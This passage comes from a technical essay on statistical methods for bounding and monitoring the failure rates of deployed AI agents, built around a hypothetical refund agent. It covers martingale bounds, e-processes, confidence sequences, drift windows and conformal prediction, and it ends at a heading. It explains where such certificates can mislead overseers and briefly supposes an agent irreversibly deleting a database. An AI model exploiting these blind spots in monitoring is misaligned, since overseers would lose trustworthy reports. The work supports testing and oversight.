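M starts at 1. If there has been no failure so far, the next run succeeds with probability 1 − pₙ₊₁, which divides M by 1 − pₙ₊₁, and fails with probability pₙ₊₁, which sets M to zero. The expected next value is therefore (1 − pₙ₊₁) × Mₙ/(1 − pₙ₊₁) = Mₙ. (If some run is certain to fail, M simply becomes zero there.)

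Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if a non-negative martingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives this from Markov's inequality and the fact that nobody can raise their expected winnings in a fair game by choosing when to stop. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching 1/δ dollars therefore has an expected final wealth of at most $1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of reaching 1/δ dollars is at most δ. Wald's test, described earlier, relies on the same argument.

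For M, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the product (1 − p₁)…(1 − pₙ) stays above δ for as long as no run has failed. Since ln(1 − p) is at most −p, taking logarithms gives

p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ ln(1/δ).

At 95 per cent confidence, the conditional failure probabilities add up to at most 3.0, so after 300 clean runs their average is at most about 1 per cent, even if the agent has memory and its behaviour drifts. The exact limit for i.i.d. runs, 1 − δ^(1/n), also applies to this average, because the average of the factors 1 − pₜ is never below their geometric mean. The shop can check the limit after every run without lowering the confidence level, since Ville's inequality holds for all n at once.

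After a failure, M stays at zero and gives no further information. The shop can prepare for this by choosing a constant c > 0 before the first run and letting each failure shrink the process by a factor of e⁻ᶜ instead of wiping it out. If N is the number of failures so far, the process exp(−cN + (1 − e⁻ᶜ)(p₁ + … + pₙ)) never rises on average, and Ville's inequality gives

p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ [cN + ln(1/δ)] / (1 − e⁻ᶜ)

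for all n at once. *DéjàVu* (2026), a paper on reaching a plurality consensus, uses Ville's inequality in the same way to compare a count of events with the sum of their conditional probabilities. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the sum is about 1.27N + 7.6. For 60 wrongful refunds in 3,000 runs, this puts the average failure probability below 2.8 per cent. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is 2.5 per cent, so for this agent it costs little to drop the i.i.d. assumption and allow repeated checks. A larger c gives a better limit when there are few failures, and letting c grow without bound brings back the zero-failure rule.

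### Repeated looks and confidence sequences

Repeated checks invalidate the stated confidence of an Azuma–Hoeffding interval, as they do for the earlier fixed-size bounds. With a 95 per cent interval based on the normal distribution, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance that at least one interval misses the true value from 5 to about 19 per cent, and a miss is certain if the checks continue indefinitely.

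In *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) repeated a simulated experiment hundreds of times. The chance that an ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval had missed the true value at least once started at 10 per cent and grew quickly.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that hold together:

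Pr( p̄ₙ lies in Cₙ for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Equivalently, the interval must be correct with probability 1 − δ whenever the analyst chooses to stop, even if that choice depends on the results. In the simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a confidence sequence kept the chance of any miss below 10 per cent throughout. Xie considers such methods well suited to deployed language models because repeated prompting and selective use of the outputs cause the same stopping problem. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses confidence sequences in a loop that modifies an agent, so the controlling program can read the interval after every round.

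### E-processes

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

One way to build an e-process is to bet against the hypothesis. Suppose the shop wants to refute the claim that every run has at least a 5 per cent chance of failing, given the past. It starts with an imaginary dollar and chooses a betting fraction b between 0 and 1/0.95. Each success multiplies its money by 1 + 0.05b, and each failure by 1 − 0.95b. If the claim is true, the shop cannot expect to gain on any run, so its chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5 per cent.

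With b = 0.84, a success multiplies the money by 1.04 and a failure by 0.2. These are the reciprocals of the factors in Wald's test of a 5 per cent failure rate against 1 per cent, and 73 clean runs are enough to reach $20. With the largest possible b, 59 clean runs are enough, as under the zero-failure rule, but a single failure loses everything. With b = 0.1, the shop would need 601 clean runs. The hypothesis can also allow many patterns of dependence and drift, in which case *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes an e-process as the lowest wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each possible distribution.

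*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies this kind of bet to systems of several agents, counting each completed mission as a success or a failure. The method does not require independence between missions or between agents. In tests with different betting fractions, the share of false certificates always stayed below the chosen limit, while the average number of missions needed for a certificate ranged from 14.6 to 403.9. A badly chosen bet therefore requires more data but does not invalidate the result. An analyst who does not know which bet is best can divide the first dollar among several.

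The hypothesis has to concern conditional probabilities, meaning each mission's chance of success given the results of earlier missions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the example of a single coin toss that decides every mission, so that either all succeed or all fail. Each mission on its own has a 50 per cent chance of success. But a $1 bet against "at most 50 per cent" that grows by half with each success has a 50 per cent chance of passing $20 after eight missions. Passing $20 correctly refutes the conditional hypothesis, since after one success all later missions are certain to succeed, but it does not refute the claim about each mission on its own.

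Correctly rejecting the hypothesis that every run had at least a 5 per cent chance of failing establishes only that some run had a lower chance. If the failure rate never changes, it must then be below 5 per cent, but otherwise the rejection gives little information about the current rate. The software for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* keeps a certificate in force once the bet has succeeded, and in a test it did so through 340 consecutive failures. This is statistically correct because later failures do not undo the evidence about earlier missions, but a shop would be badly misled if it read the certificate as a description of its agent today.

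Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use betting to decide when a developer can stop testing. They assume that the developer fixes or plans for each kind of failure once it has appeared, so only unseen kinds remain a danger. They target the probability that the next session produces a new kind of failure. This probability cannot rise as testing continues, and a developer will check it repeatedly.

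New kinds of failure are common early in testing, so an early bet that they are rare would lose money. Li and colleagues divide the starting dollar among bets that begin at different times, so that the later bets avoid these losses. On SWE-Chat, a collection of real coding-agent traces, this gave tighter limits than the standard Good–Turing method, even when the Good–Turing limits only had to hold for a single look at the data.

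Unlike a martingale bound on past runs, their method bounds a probability for the next session. This works because, in the basic version, tasks are i.i.d. draws from the population the agent will serve. An extension allows test tasks from a different distribution, but the target distribution is still fixed. The bounded probability also excludes known kinds of failure, so a refund agent that keeps making the same mistake could have a bound close to zero.

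### Formulas for a changing average

For the two-sided interval around p̄ₙ, the shop can use a formula by Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, a version of a paper that *The Annals of Statistics* published in 2021. For failure indicators, the formula gives the interval p̂ ± w, where

w = (1/n)·√( (n/4 + ρ)·ln[ (n/4 + ρ)/(δ²ρ) ] ).

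The shop chooses ρ before it sees any results. With δ = 0.05, a value of 30 makes the interval nearly as narrow as possible at 1,000 runs. Even if the test runs to 100 times the planned length, the interval is only about 20 per cent wider than it would be with the best ρ for that length.

This formula, like Hoeffding's, assumes the largest possible variance. A second formula by Howard and colleagues adapts to the data. It adds up the squared differences between each Zᵢ and the average of the earlier results, and calls the total V (or 1, if the total is smaller). At 95 per cent confidence, the half-width is

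[ 1.7·√( V·(ln ln(2V) + 3.8) ) + 3.4·ln ln(2V) + 13 ] / n.

Both formulas track the average conditional failure probability even when it changes. Some confidence sequences don't, including a popular closed-form one by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that requires every run to have the same conditional mean. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) tests it on simulated data whose mean drops from 0.8 to 0.2 after about 1,000 observations. The Waudby-Smith and Ramdas sequence stops tracking the running average, while the paper's own sequence and that of Howard and colleagues follow it.

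The sequence by Chugg and Ramdas starts by predicting each result from the earlier ones, as Ẑᵢ = (½ + Z₁ + … + Zᵢ₋₁)/i. It then measures the total surprise,

U = 8 + Σ ψ(|Zᵢ − Ẑᵢ|), with ψ(x) = −ln(1 − x) − x,

and at 95 per cent confidence the half-width is

(2/n)·√( U·[ ln(5/(1 − e^(−U/4))) + ½·ln(2U) ] ).

The number 8 comes from setting a tuning parameter to 0.25, the recommended value. The formula applies only once U reaches about 13. If no run fails, U stays below that threshold, so the shop would use the zero-failure rule instead.

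The table compares half-widths, in percentage points, for an agent that fails in 2 per cent of its runs, with the failures evenly spaced. The last row gives the distance from the observed rate to the upper limit, using the failure-count formula with c = 0.5.

| Method (95% confidence) | Looks allowed | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding | One | 14 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
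| Howard and colleagues, ρ = 30 | Any number | 19 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Howard and colleagues, adapting to the variance | Any number | 19 | 3.4 | 0.75 |
| Chugg and Ramdas | Any number | 14 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Failure count, upper limit only | Any number | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.62 |

At 1,000 runs, allowing unlimited looks at the data widens the Azuma–Hoeffding interval by only about a tenth. When failures are rare, the formulas that adapt to the variance narrow the interval by more than that.

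Chugg and Ramdas report that their sequence is the tightest closed-form one they have found for changing means, at sample sizes up to about a million. For this agent, it is the narrower of the two adaptive sequences only up to a little over 1,000 runs. Chugg and Ramdas note that their bound is looser for skewed data, and a good agent's failure indicators are very skewed. The function ψ gives heavy weight to large surprises, and a failure is a large surprise when an agent rarely fails. At a 2 per cent failure rate, the average of ψ is about six times its theoretical minimum of half the variance.

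If the shop cares only about the upper limit, the simple count does best at all three sample sizes.

An analyst can keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit seen so far only if the mean is constant, because every interval in the sequence then covers the same number. If the rate may change, the intervals can cover different averages, so the analyst cannot apply a low upper limit from March to June.

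### A correct average can hide a bad present

Suppose the refund agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each of 900 runs. Its provider then changes the model, which raises the chance to 20 per cent in each of the next 100 runs. The average over the 1,000 runs is 2.9 per cent. If the shop sees 29 failures, the failure-count formula gives an upper limit of 4.4 per cent on that average. The limit is correct for the average, but the current failure rate is more than four times the limit. After another 100 runs at 20 per cent, the average has risen only to 4.5 per cent.

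A record with no failures can also hide a change in the failure rate. If an agent had no chance of failing in its first 290 runs and a 25 per cent chance in each of the next ten, it would still complete all 300 without a failure about 6 per cent of the time, so the zero-failure rule cannot exclude this history at 95 per cent confidence. The average chance of failure over the 300 runs is 0.8 per cent, which is within the rule's bound of about 1 per cent.

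The shop could apply the bound to only the last 100 runs, if it chooses that window in advance. In the example with the model change, the observed failure rate in the window would be around 20 per cent, plus or minus 14 points. That is enough to see that something is wrong, but the bound still applies to an average over past runs. A bound on the next run requires an assumption about how much the failure probability can change, which the next section discusses.

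### One long session without resets

An agent that watches the shop's inbox around the clock may never reset, so the shop has one long session instead of many runs. It can still mark each step, for example with 1 if the agent's notes misstate the refund policy at that moment and 0 otherwise. The martingale bound applies to these indicators, but it only covers their average conditional probability over the observed steps. When the notes rarely change, the previous step almost determines the next indicator, so this average is nearly the observed share of 1s. It is little guide to how often the notes would be wrong in the long run.

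Mixing bounds estimate that long-run share, assuming that the influence of the present state fades at a known rate. For a Markov chain, a number λ between 0 and 1 limits the fraction of a departure from the long-run average that can carry over to the next step. Steps are independent when λ = 0, while at λ = 0.99 a departure can take about 69 steps to shrink by half.

Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, prove that for such a chain

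Pr( |p̂ − π| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp( −2nε²·(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) ),

where π is the long-run share of steps marked 1. This is Hoeffding's inequality with n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) in place of n. At λ = 0.99, 10,000 steps are worth about 50 independent ones, and the 95 per cent interval is 19 percentage points wide on either side instead of 1.4. Unlike the sample size from the design effect, this one can go straight into Hoeffding's formula, because the theorem proves the bound in that form.

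*A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a shorter proof and explains why no better factor works for every chain. The extreme case for a given λ is the "laziest" chain, which stays in its current state with probability λ and otherwise makes a fresh draw. The reported coin tosses in the first section form such a chain with λ = 0.9, so 1,000 reports count as about 53 independent tosses.

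In practice the shop does not know λ. Kachaiev notes that an upper limit on it is enough, but the shop still has to find that limit. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) shows how to compute a confidence interval for the speed of mixing from the same path the analyst wants to use. The method covers reversible chains, which look the same run forwards or backwards. A conversation with tools is unlikely to be reversible. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) extends the approach to non-reversible chains.

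Both methods assume that the analyst observes the chain's states, which for an agent would include everything in its memory that affects its next step. They also need a path long enough to visit the rare states. If the agent writes a mistaken note once in 50,000 steps and then keeps it for 5,000, a session of 10,000 steps will probably show no sign of this slow change. The chain would then appear to mix quickly, and the estimate of λ would be much too low.

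Theoretical work on agents often avoids this problem by assumption. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026), which studies agents that choose among very many tools, assumes that averages over logged steps converge at the usual rate, through either mixing or a martingale property. Its later theorems depend on this assumption, so an analyst who wants to apply them has to show that it holds for the agent at hand.

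The common mixing bounds also assume stationarity. The main theorem by Fan and colleagues requires the session to begin in its long-run distribution, whereas a real session usually begins with an empty memory. They extend the result to other starting points, but the bound is looser. If the chain spends 1 per cent of its time in the starting state, the bound on the error probability grows by a factor of 100, which widens the margin in the example from 19 to 29 points. Another extension allows the transition probabilities to vary over time, but it still compares the observed share with a single long-run distribution, so it does not cover a model update that changes how often the notes are wrong.

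Mixing bounds fail if the agent takes an irreversible action. Suppose it deletes the order database, with no backup, at step 6,000. The session can never return to its earlier states, so the influence of that step does not fade and λ is 1. The effective sample size is then zero. The remaining 4,000 steps all have the same loss. The shop has one observation of how long the agent takes to delete the database, and only new sessions can provide more.

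## What can be said about the next run

The martingale bounds limit the average probability of failure over past runs. When a new refund request arrives, the shop would rather have a bound on pₙ₊₁, the probability that the next run fails, but past runs alone cannot provide one, however many there are.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose agent A never fails, and agent B behaves exactly like A for its first n runs but fails in every later run, perhaps because of a scheduled model update. The shop has n traces from one of the two agents and a method that computes an upper limit U on pₙ₊₁ from them. The method is valid if, for every possible agent, pₙ₊₁ ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ.

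For agent B, pₙ₊₁ = 1, so a valid method must return a limit of at least 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. U depends only on the traces and perhaps some random numbers, and the traces of A and B have the same distribution. The method must therefore return a limit of at least 1 for agent A with the same probability. Every probability is at most 1, so this limit gives no information about an agent that never fails.

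The argument also holds if A sometimes fails. For any agent, there could be another that copies it for n runs and then always fails, so a valid method almost always returns a useless limit for the next run. More runs or more detailed traces don't help, because B's traces match A's in every detail. The martingale bounds avoid the problem because their target, the average over the first n runs, is the same for both agents. To bound the next run, the shop needs an assumption that links the future to the past.

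### A failure rate that changes slowly

The simplest such assumption is that the failure probability changes by at most Δ from one run to the next. The shop can then estimate pₙ₊₁ with the observed failure rate p̂ in its last w runs.

This estimate has two sources of error. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, p̂ lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2w)) of the average failure probability in the window, with probability at least 1 − δ. That average can itself differ from pₙ₊₁. The latest run is one step away from the next one, so its failure probability differs by at most Δ. For the run before it the difference is at most 2Δ, and for the first run in the window at most wΔ. The average of these limits is Δ(w + 1)/2, so

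|p̂ − pₙ₊₁| ≤ √( ln(2/δ)/(2w) ) + Δ(w + 1)/2.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window:

w = (ln(2/δ)/2)^(1/3) · Δ^(−2/3).

For Δ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the best window is about 570 runs, which gives a sampling error of 0.057 and a drift term of 0.028, for a total of about 0.085. If the shop used its last 3,000 runs instead, the sampling error would fall to 0.025 but the drift term would rise to 0.15. With equal weights, extending the window past about 570 runs raises the total, because each older run adds more possible drift than it removes in sampling error. Giving recent runs more weight lowers the total only slightly, to 0.082 with the best weights, which fall in a straight line to zero over about 820 runs.

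With the best window, the total error is roughly proportional to the cube root of Δ, so the failure rate would have to change eight times more slowly to halve the error. The shop can get a tighter bound if no run in the window fails. By the zero-failure rule, the average failure probability in the window is then at most 3.0/w with 95 per cent confidence, and adding the drift term gives an upper limit on pₙ₊₁.

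| Largest change per run, Δ | Best window | Total error | Best window if no run fails | Upper limit on pₙ₊₁ if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 123 runs | 0.18 | 77 runs | 7.8% |
| 0.0001 | 569 runs | 0.085 | 245 runs | 2.5% |
| 0.00001 | 2,642 runs | 0.040 | 774 runs | 0.8% |

The shop has to choose Δ and the window before it sees the results. At 300 requests a week, Δ = 0.0001 allows the failure rate to rise by up to three percentage points a week. That may be more than enough to cover customers slowly learning which excuses work, but it is far too small to cover a model update that raises the failure rate from 1 to 20 per cent between two runs, or a mistaken note in the agent's memory that affects every later request.

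Past runs can show that a chosen Δ is too small, for example if two windows have very different failure rates, but not that it is large enough, because agent B's record also looks steady until it fails. The shop can, however, enforce the assumption for changes it makes itself. If it sends requests to a new version of the agent at random, and raises that version's share by at most 0.01 percentage points per request, the change cannot move the failure probability by more than 0.0001 per run, however bad the new version is.

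### Choosing the window without knowing Δ

Learning theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s, for learners that pick a classifier from data whose distribution drifts. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarises the main result. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If this distance is at most Δ between consecutive distributions, the best achievable error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), where ν measures how many different patterns the classifiers can fit. The cube root is the same as in the shop's calculation.

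Later work replaced total variation with discrepancy, which counts only the differences that matter for the problem. For a given set of functions, the discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference in the average value of any function in the set. For the shop, the only function is the failure indicator, so the discrepancy is the difference in failure rates. If customers switch from kettles to teapots and the agent fails equally often on both, the distribution of requests changes a great deal but the discrepancy is zero.

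All these results require a known limit on the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal remove this requirement with an algorithm that compares the average over the last r observations with the average over the last 2r. If the difference is small enough to be sampling error, the algorithm doubles the window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise it stops. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the smallest error bound that any window could give if the drift were known.

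The algorithm as written has such large constants that, for a single failure indicator, it always extends the window to at least 1,024 runs if that many are available, even if the agent went from never failing to always failing within them. The proof also assumes independent observations. The algorithm estimates the current distribution, so predicting the next run requires a further assumption about how the distribution changes before that run. A follow-up, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), also estimates the sampling error from the data, which can give a tighter bound.

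Adaptive windows improve the estimate, but the shop still can't calculate how accurate it is, because the error bound includes the unknown distance between the current distribution and earlier ones. Running a batch of test requests every day would give the shop many observations from each day's distribution, so it could estimate past changes more directly. It would still have to assume that tomorrow's change will be no larger than the past ones.

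### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range for the next outcome instead of estimating its probability. Suppose the shop records how much money each run paid out in violation of policy, and the largest loss in 99 runs was $60. If the next run comes from the same process, its loss is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the losses, apart from ties. It has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being larger than all the others, so the next run will lose at most $60 with probability at least 99 per cent.

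Split conformal prediction gives every run a score and uses the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n past scores as a limit. The next run's score is at most this limit with probability at least 1 − α, the target coverage. This guarantee requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. I.i.d. runs are exchangeable, but agent B's are not, because its failures all come at the end.

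The 99 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the shop might have collected. For the set it actually has, the chance of a loss above $60 may be more than 1 per cent. By the zero-failure rule, the shop can be 95 per cent confident only that this chance is below 3 per cent. A PAC bound is a statement of this second kind.

Conformal prediction also needs a score with more than two values. Applied to the failure indicator itself, it can only give a limit of 0, which means the next run is predicted to succeed, or 1, which allows either outcome. Zhang and Kang nevertheless report a conformal bound of 0.154 for a coding agent that failed on 14.2 per cent of its tasks. Their formula would return 1 for these binary data, so the reported number must come from some other calculation.

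Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. With the tasks fixed, changing only the model's temperature or numerical precision altered the scores and made the stated reliability too optimistic.

### Giving recent runs more weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much coverage conformal prediction loses when the runs are not exchangeable. Their version gives each past run i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted quantile of the scores. If the runs are independent but their distribution changes, the loss of coverage is at most

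2·Σ wᵢ·dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of run i and that of the next run. The loss is small if the runs with large weights resemble the next one. A more general version of the bound also allows dependent runs. If the runs are exchangeable after all, the weights cost no coverage.

Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε per run, and each run's weight is ρ times that of the run after it. The loss of coverage is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). For ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this is 0.02, so a 95 per cent limit holds for the next run with probability at least 93 per cent. Raising ρ to 0.999 makes more use of old data but increases the maximum loss to 20 percentage points. A smaller ρ reduces the loss but leaves too little data for high coverage. At ρ = 0.99, the past runs have a total weight of about 99, so the method cannot give a finite limit with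 more than 99 per cent coverage.

If behaviour changed suddenly k runs ago, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this limit is 37 percentage points after 100 runs and 5 after 300. Immediately after a change, the bound allows a complete loss of coverage. Barber and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for a completely new distribution without further assumptions.

On simulated data that drifted over 2,000 observations, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8 per cent of the outcomes, against a target of 90 per cent. Giving recent observations more weight (ρ = 0.99) raised coverage to 88.8 per cent, and coverage reached 90.7 per cent when the prediction model also gave more weight to recent data. On real electricity data, the weights raised coverage from 85.2 to 89.0 per cent.

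The shop can choose sensible weights with only a rough idea of how its requests change, but it needs an upper limit on the distances dᵢ to calculate the loss. Because the loss is added to the error rate, it matters most for rare failures. If the shop aims for an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a loss of two percentage points allows an error rate of up to 2.1 per cent, 21 times the target.

Weights can also correct for a known change in the mix of requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when confident enough. When the share of out-of-scope requests was raised to 30 per cent, the share of answers that were correct fell to 75.3 per cent. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered only 45.5 per cent of requests. Reweighting cannot help if the requests look the same but the correct answers change, as they would if the shop shortened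 its refund period to 14 days. The shop would then need newly labelled runs.

### Adjusting the limit after every run

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the distribution changes, but promise less. Their method predicts each outcome, checks whether the prediction was right, and adjusts the next one. It keeps a working error rate αₜ, which starts at α₁ and changes after every run:

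αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the share of wrong predictions the shop is willing to accept, errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate and widens the next range, while a correct prediction makes the next range slightly narrower.

If αₜ drops below 0, the method predicts that anything may happen. This cannot be wrong, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the predicted range is empty and always wrong, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The adjustments over T runs add up to the difference between the last working rate and the first, which gives

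|(err₁ + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With that value and α = α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.181 after 1,000 runs and 0.018 after 10,000. The share of wrong predictions after 10,000 runs is therefore between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent, whatever the agent did. The bound needs no δ because it holds for every possible sequence of outcomes.

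This is consistent with the argument about agents A and B, because the bound gives no probability for any particular run. If agent B began to overpay in every run, the shop's limits, starting from a working rate of 0.1, could be wrong up to 23 times in a row before they covered every possible loss. A method could meet the target without using any data about the agent, by predicting a range that includes every possible outcome in nine runs out of ten and an empty range in the tenth.

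Adaptive conformal inference controls how often the shop's predictions are wrong, not how often the agent fails. If the agent wrongly paid $500 in every run, a predicted limit of $500 would always be correct. To prevent losses, the shop has to act on the limit, for example by passing a request to an employee when the limit is too high.

Even if the runs are i.i.d., the working rate keeps changing, and so does the chance of a wrong prediction. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine how much of this fluctuation is unavoidable. If each prediction is wrong with probability 10 per cent, the number of errors in T runs varies by about 0.3√T, or 30 errors in 10,000 runs. If a long-run guarantee allows deviations of this order or larger, a method can satisfy it and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on i.i.d. data, up to a constant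 factor. A tighter guarantee forces the method to alter some predictions just to correct the error count. The paper's algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the error count is about to break the guarantee.

A stricter rule would keep the number of errors within the limit after every run. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) shows that this requires wider ranges even if the data are i.i.d. and their distribution is known. With a limit of one error in ten runs, the first nine predictions must cover every possible outcome.

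On agent workloads, adaptive conformal inference can also correct limits that are too conservative. *Green SARC* (2026), a system that controls the cost and carbon emissions of agents, calibrated its limits on short conversations, then applied them to long ones. The fixed limits held in 98.8 per cent of cases against a target of 90 per cent, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. With γ = 0.02, the adaptive method lowered coverage to 90.0 per cent. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar update while training an agent, but guarantees the target coverage only in the long run and only if the agent's policy converges.

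### When the shop does not see every outcome

The update needs errₜ after every run, so someone has to check whether each refund followed the policy. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates the working rate only after runs whose outcomes become known. The resulting bound covers those runs, and extending it to the rest requires further assumptions. The shop could justify such an assumption by checking a random sample of runs, but not by checking only those that led to complaints.

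The shop's own decisions can also cause missing outcomes. If an employee takes over a request, the shop never learns whether the agent would have failed. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which the system receives the right answer only when it requests it instead of making a prediction. Each request counts as an error, so the system has to balance the information it gains against the predictions it gives up.

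Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested methods that withhold a language model's output when its reliability score is too low. The study used six open-weight models on tasks that included answering questions and extracting names from text. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of these tests, as did an adaptive method at each of seven step sizes. But under gradual change, the adaptive method reduced the rate of violations from 60 to 4 per cent.

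The failures occur partly because the adaptive rule counts a withheld output as having no error. If it withholds half of all outputs and 20 per cent of the rest are wrong, its average error is 10 per cent, but an output that reaches a user still has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The rule as Kotte prints it also lowers the threshold after an error, which would let more outputs through. If the experiments used this version, they are weak evidence about the method of Gibbs and Candès.

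Kotte also shows that if a share μ of all outputs is wrong, and at most a share α of the released outputs may be wrong, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. If a model update raised the refund agent's failure rate to 20 per cent and the shop wanted at most 5 per cent among the requests left to the agent, employees would have to take over at least about 16 per cent of all requests. They would have to take over more if the shop could not tell exactly which runs would fail.

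### Conformal methods on whole agent runs

A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), notes that standard conformal methods do not directly apply to the steps of an agent's run, because earlier steps affect later ones. One solution, as with failure counts, is to treat a whole run as a single observation. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts a run as covered only if the prediction at every step was right. An operator cannot check this while the agent works, because doing so requires the correct answer for each step.

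Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also use whole runs, and decide which ones to accept and which to interrupt or send to a person. They score the risk of each step, combine the scores into one for the run, and accept the run if this is below a threshold. The threshold is the highest one for which

(1 + number of accepted failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α

in n past runs. With 99 past runs and α = 0.08, it would allow seven accepted failures. If the runs are exchangeable, the probability that the next run fails and the system accepts it anyway is at most 8 per cent.

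The paper's most realistic test used a program that retrieved public text passages and called simple tools but did not include a language model. The second half of the tasks was much harder than the first. With a threshold based only on the final answer, accepted failures rose to 35.5 per cent of all tasks. With a fixed threshold for whole runs, they were 22.9 per cent. The full method, which also gives more weight to similar past runs, kept them at 5.5 per cent by intervening in 86.4 per cent of the tasks.

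The 5.5 per cent is a share of all tasks, but the system accepted only 13.6 per cent of them, so about 40 per cent of the accepted runs failed. A shop that wants to trust the refunds it lets through needs a limit on the failure rate among accepted runs, which the method does not control. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found the same problem in decision systems based on language models. When the data changed, conformal prediction sets exceeded the limit on errors among accepted decisions in a third to a half of the tests.

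For runs that drift, Opoku and Banahene add a term for the distance between current and past runs. They must assume that similar runs have similar risks, and they estimate how strong this relationship is from past data. In one test, the median margin after the change was 67.5 percentage points, which made the bound almost useless, although the observed rate of accepted failures was only 0.3 per cent. They present the margin as a warning that the old data no longer fit, rather than as a certificate.

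In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply calibrated thresholds to real language-model agents to save computation. After each of the first six rounds of a run, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activations and stops the run if failure looks likely. The thresholds are meant to let at least 90 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded continue to the end. The tests used three small models on a crafting game and a simulated web shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and task. At the 90 per cent target, the best setting saved 60.2 per cent of the generated tokens.

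Ruan and colleagues found that a conformal threshold could miss the target with few calibration runs, so they used Clopper–Pearson limits instead. For a formal guarantee, they fix all the thresholds and then test them once on fresh runs. By the zero-failure rule, the highest continuation rate that 114 successful runs can then certify for such runs is 97.4 per cent. But each crafting task appears eight times in the data, so these runs may provide less evidence than 114 independent ones.

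## Estimating the time to first failure from truncated runs

Most tests of agents cut off each run at a step limit, so a run recorded as Z = 0 might have failed later. This causes no problem if every run has the same limit and the deployed agent never works for longer. Otherwise the shop also needs to know when failures happen. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, handles such data.

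### Hazard and censoring

Let T be the step at which a run first breaks the requirement. The hazard at step t is the chance of failing at that step, given no failure so far:

h(t) = Pr( T = t | T ≥ t ).

To get past step t without a failure, a run has to get past every step up to t, so the survival probability is a product:

S(t) = Pr( T > t ) = (1 − h(1))·(1 − h(2))·…·(1 − h(t)).

A run is censored if observation stops before it fails. The shop then knows only that T is larger than the number of steps it saw. A patient who withdraws from a medical trial, or is still alive when it ends, is censored in the same way.

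### Ten runs by the Kaplan–Meier method

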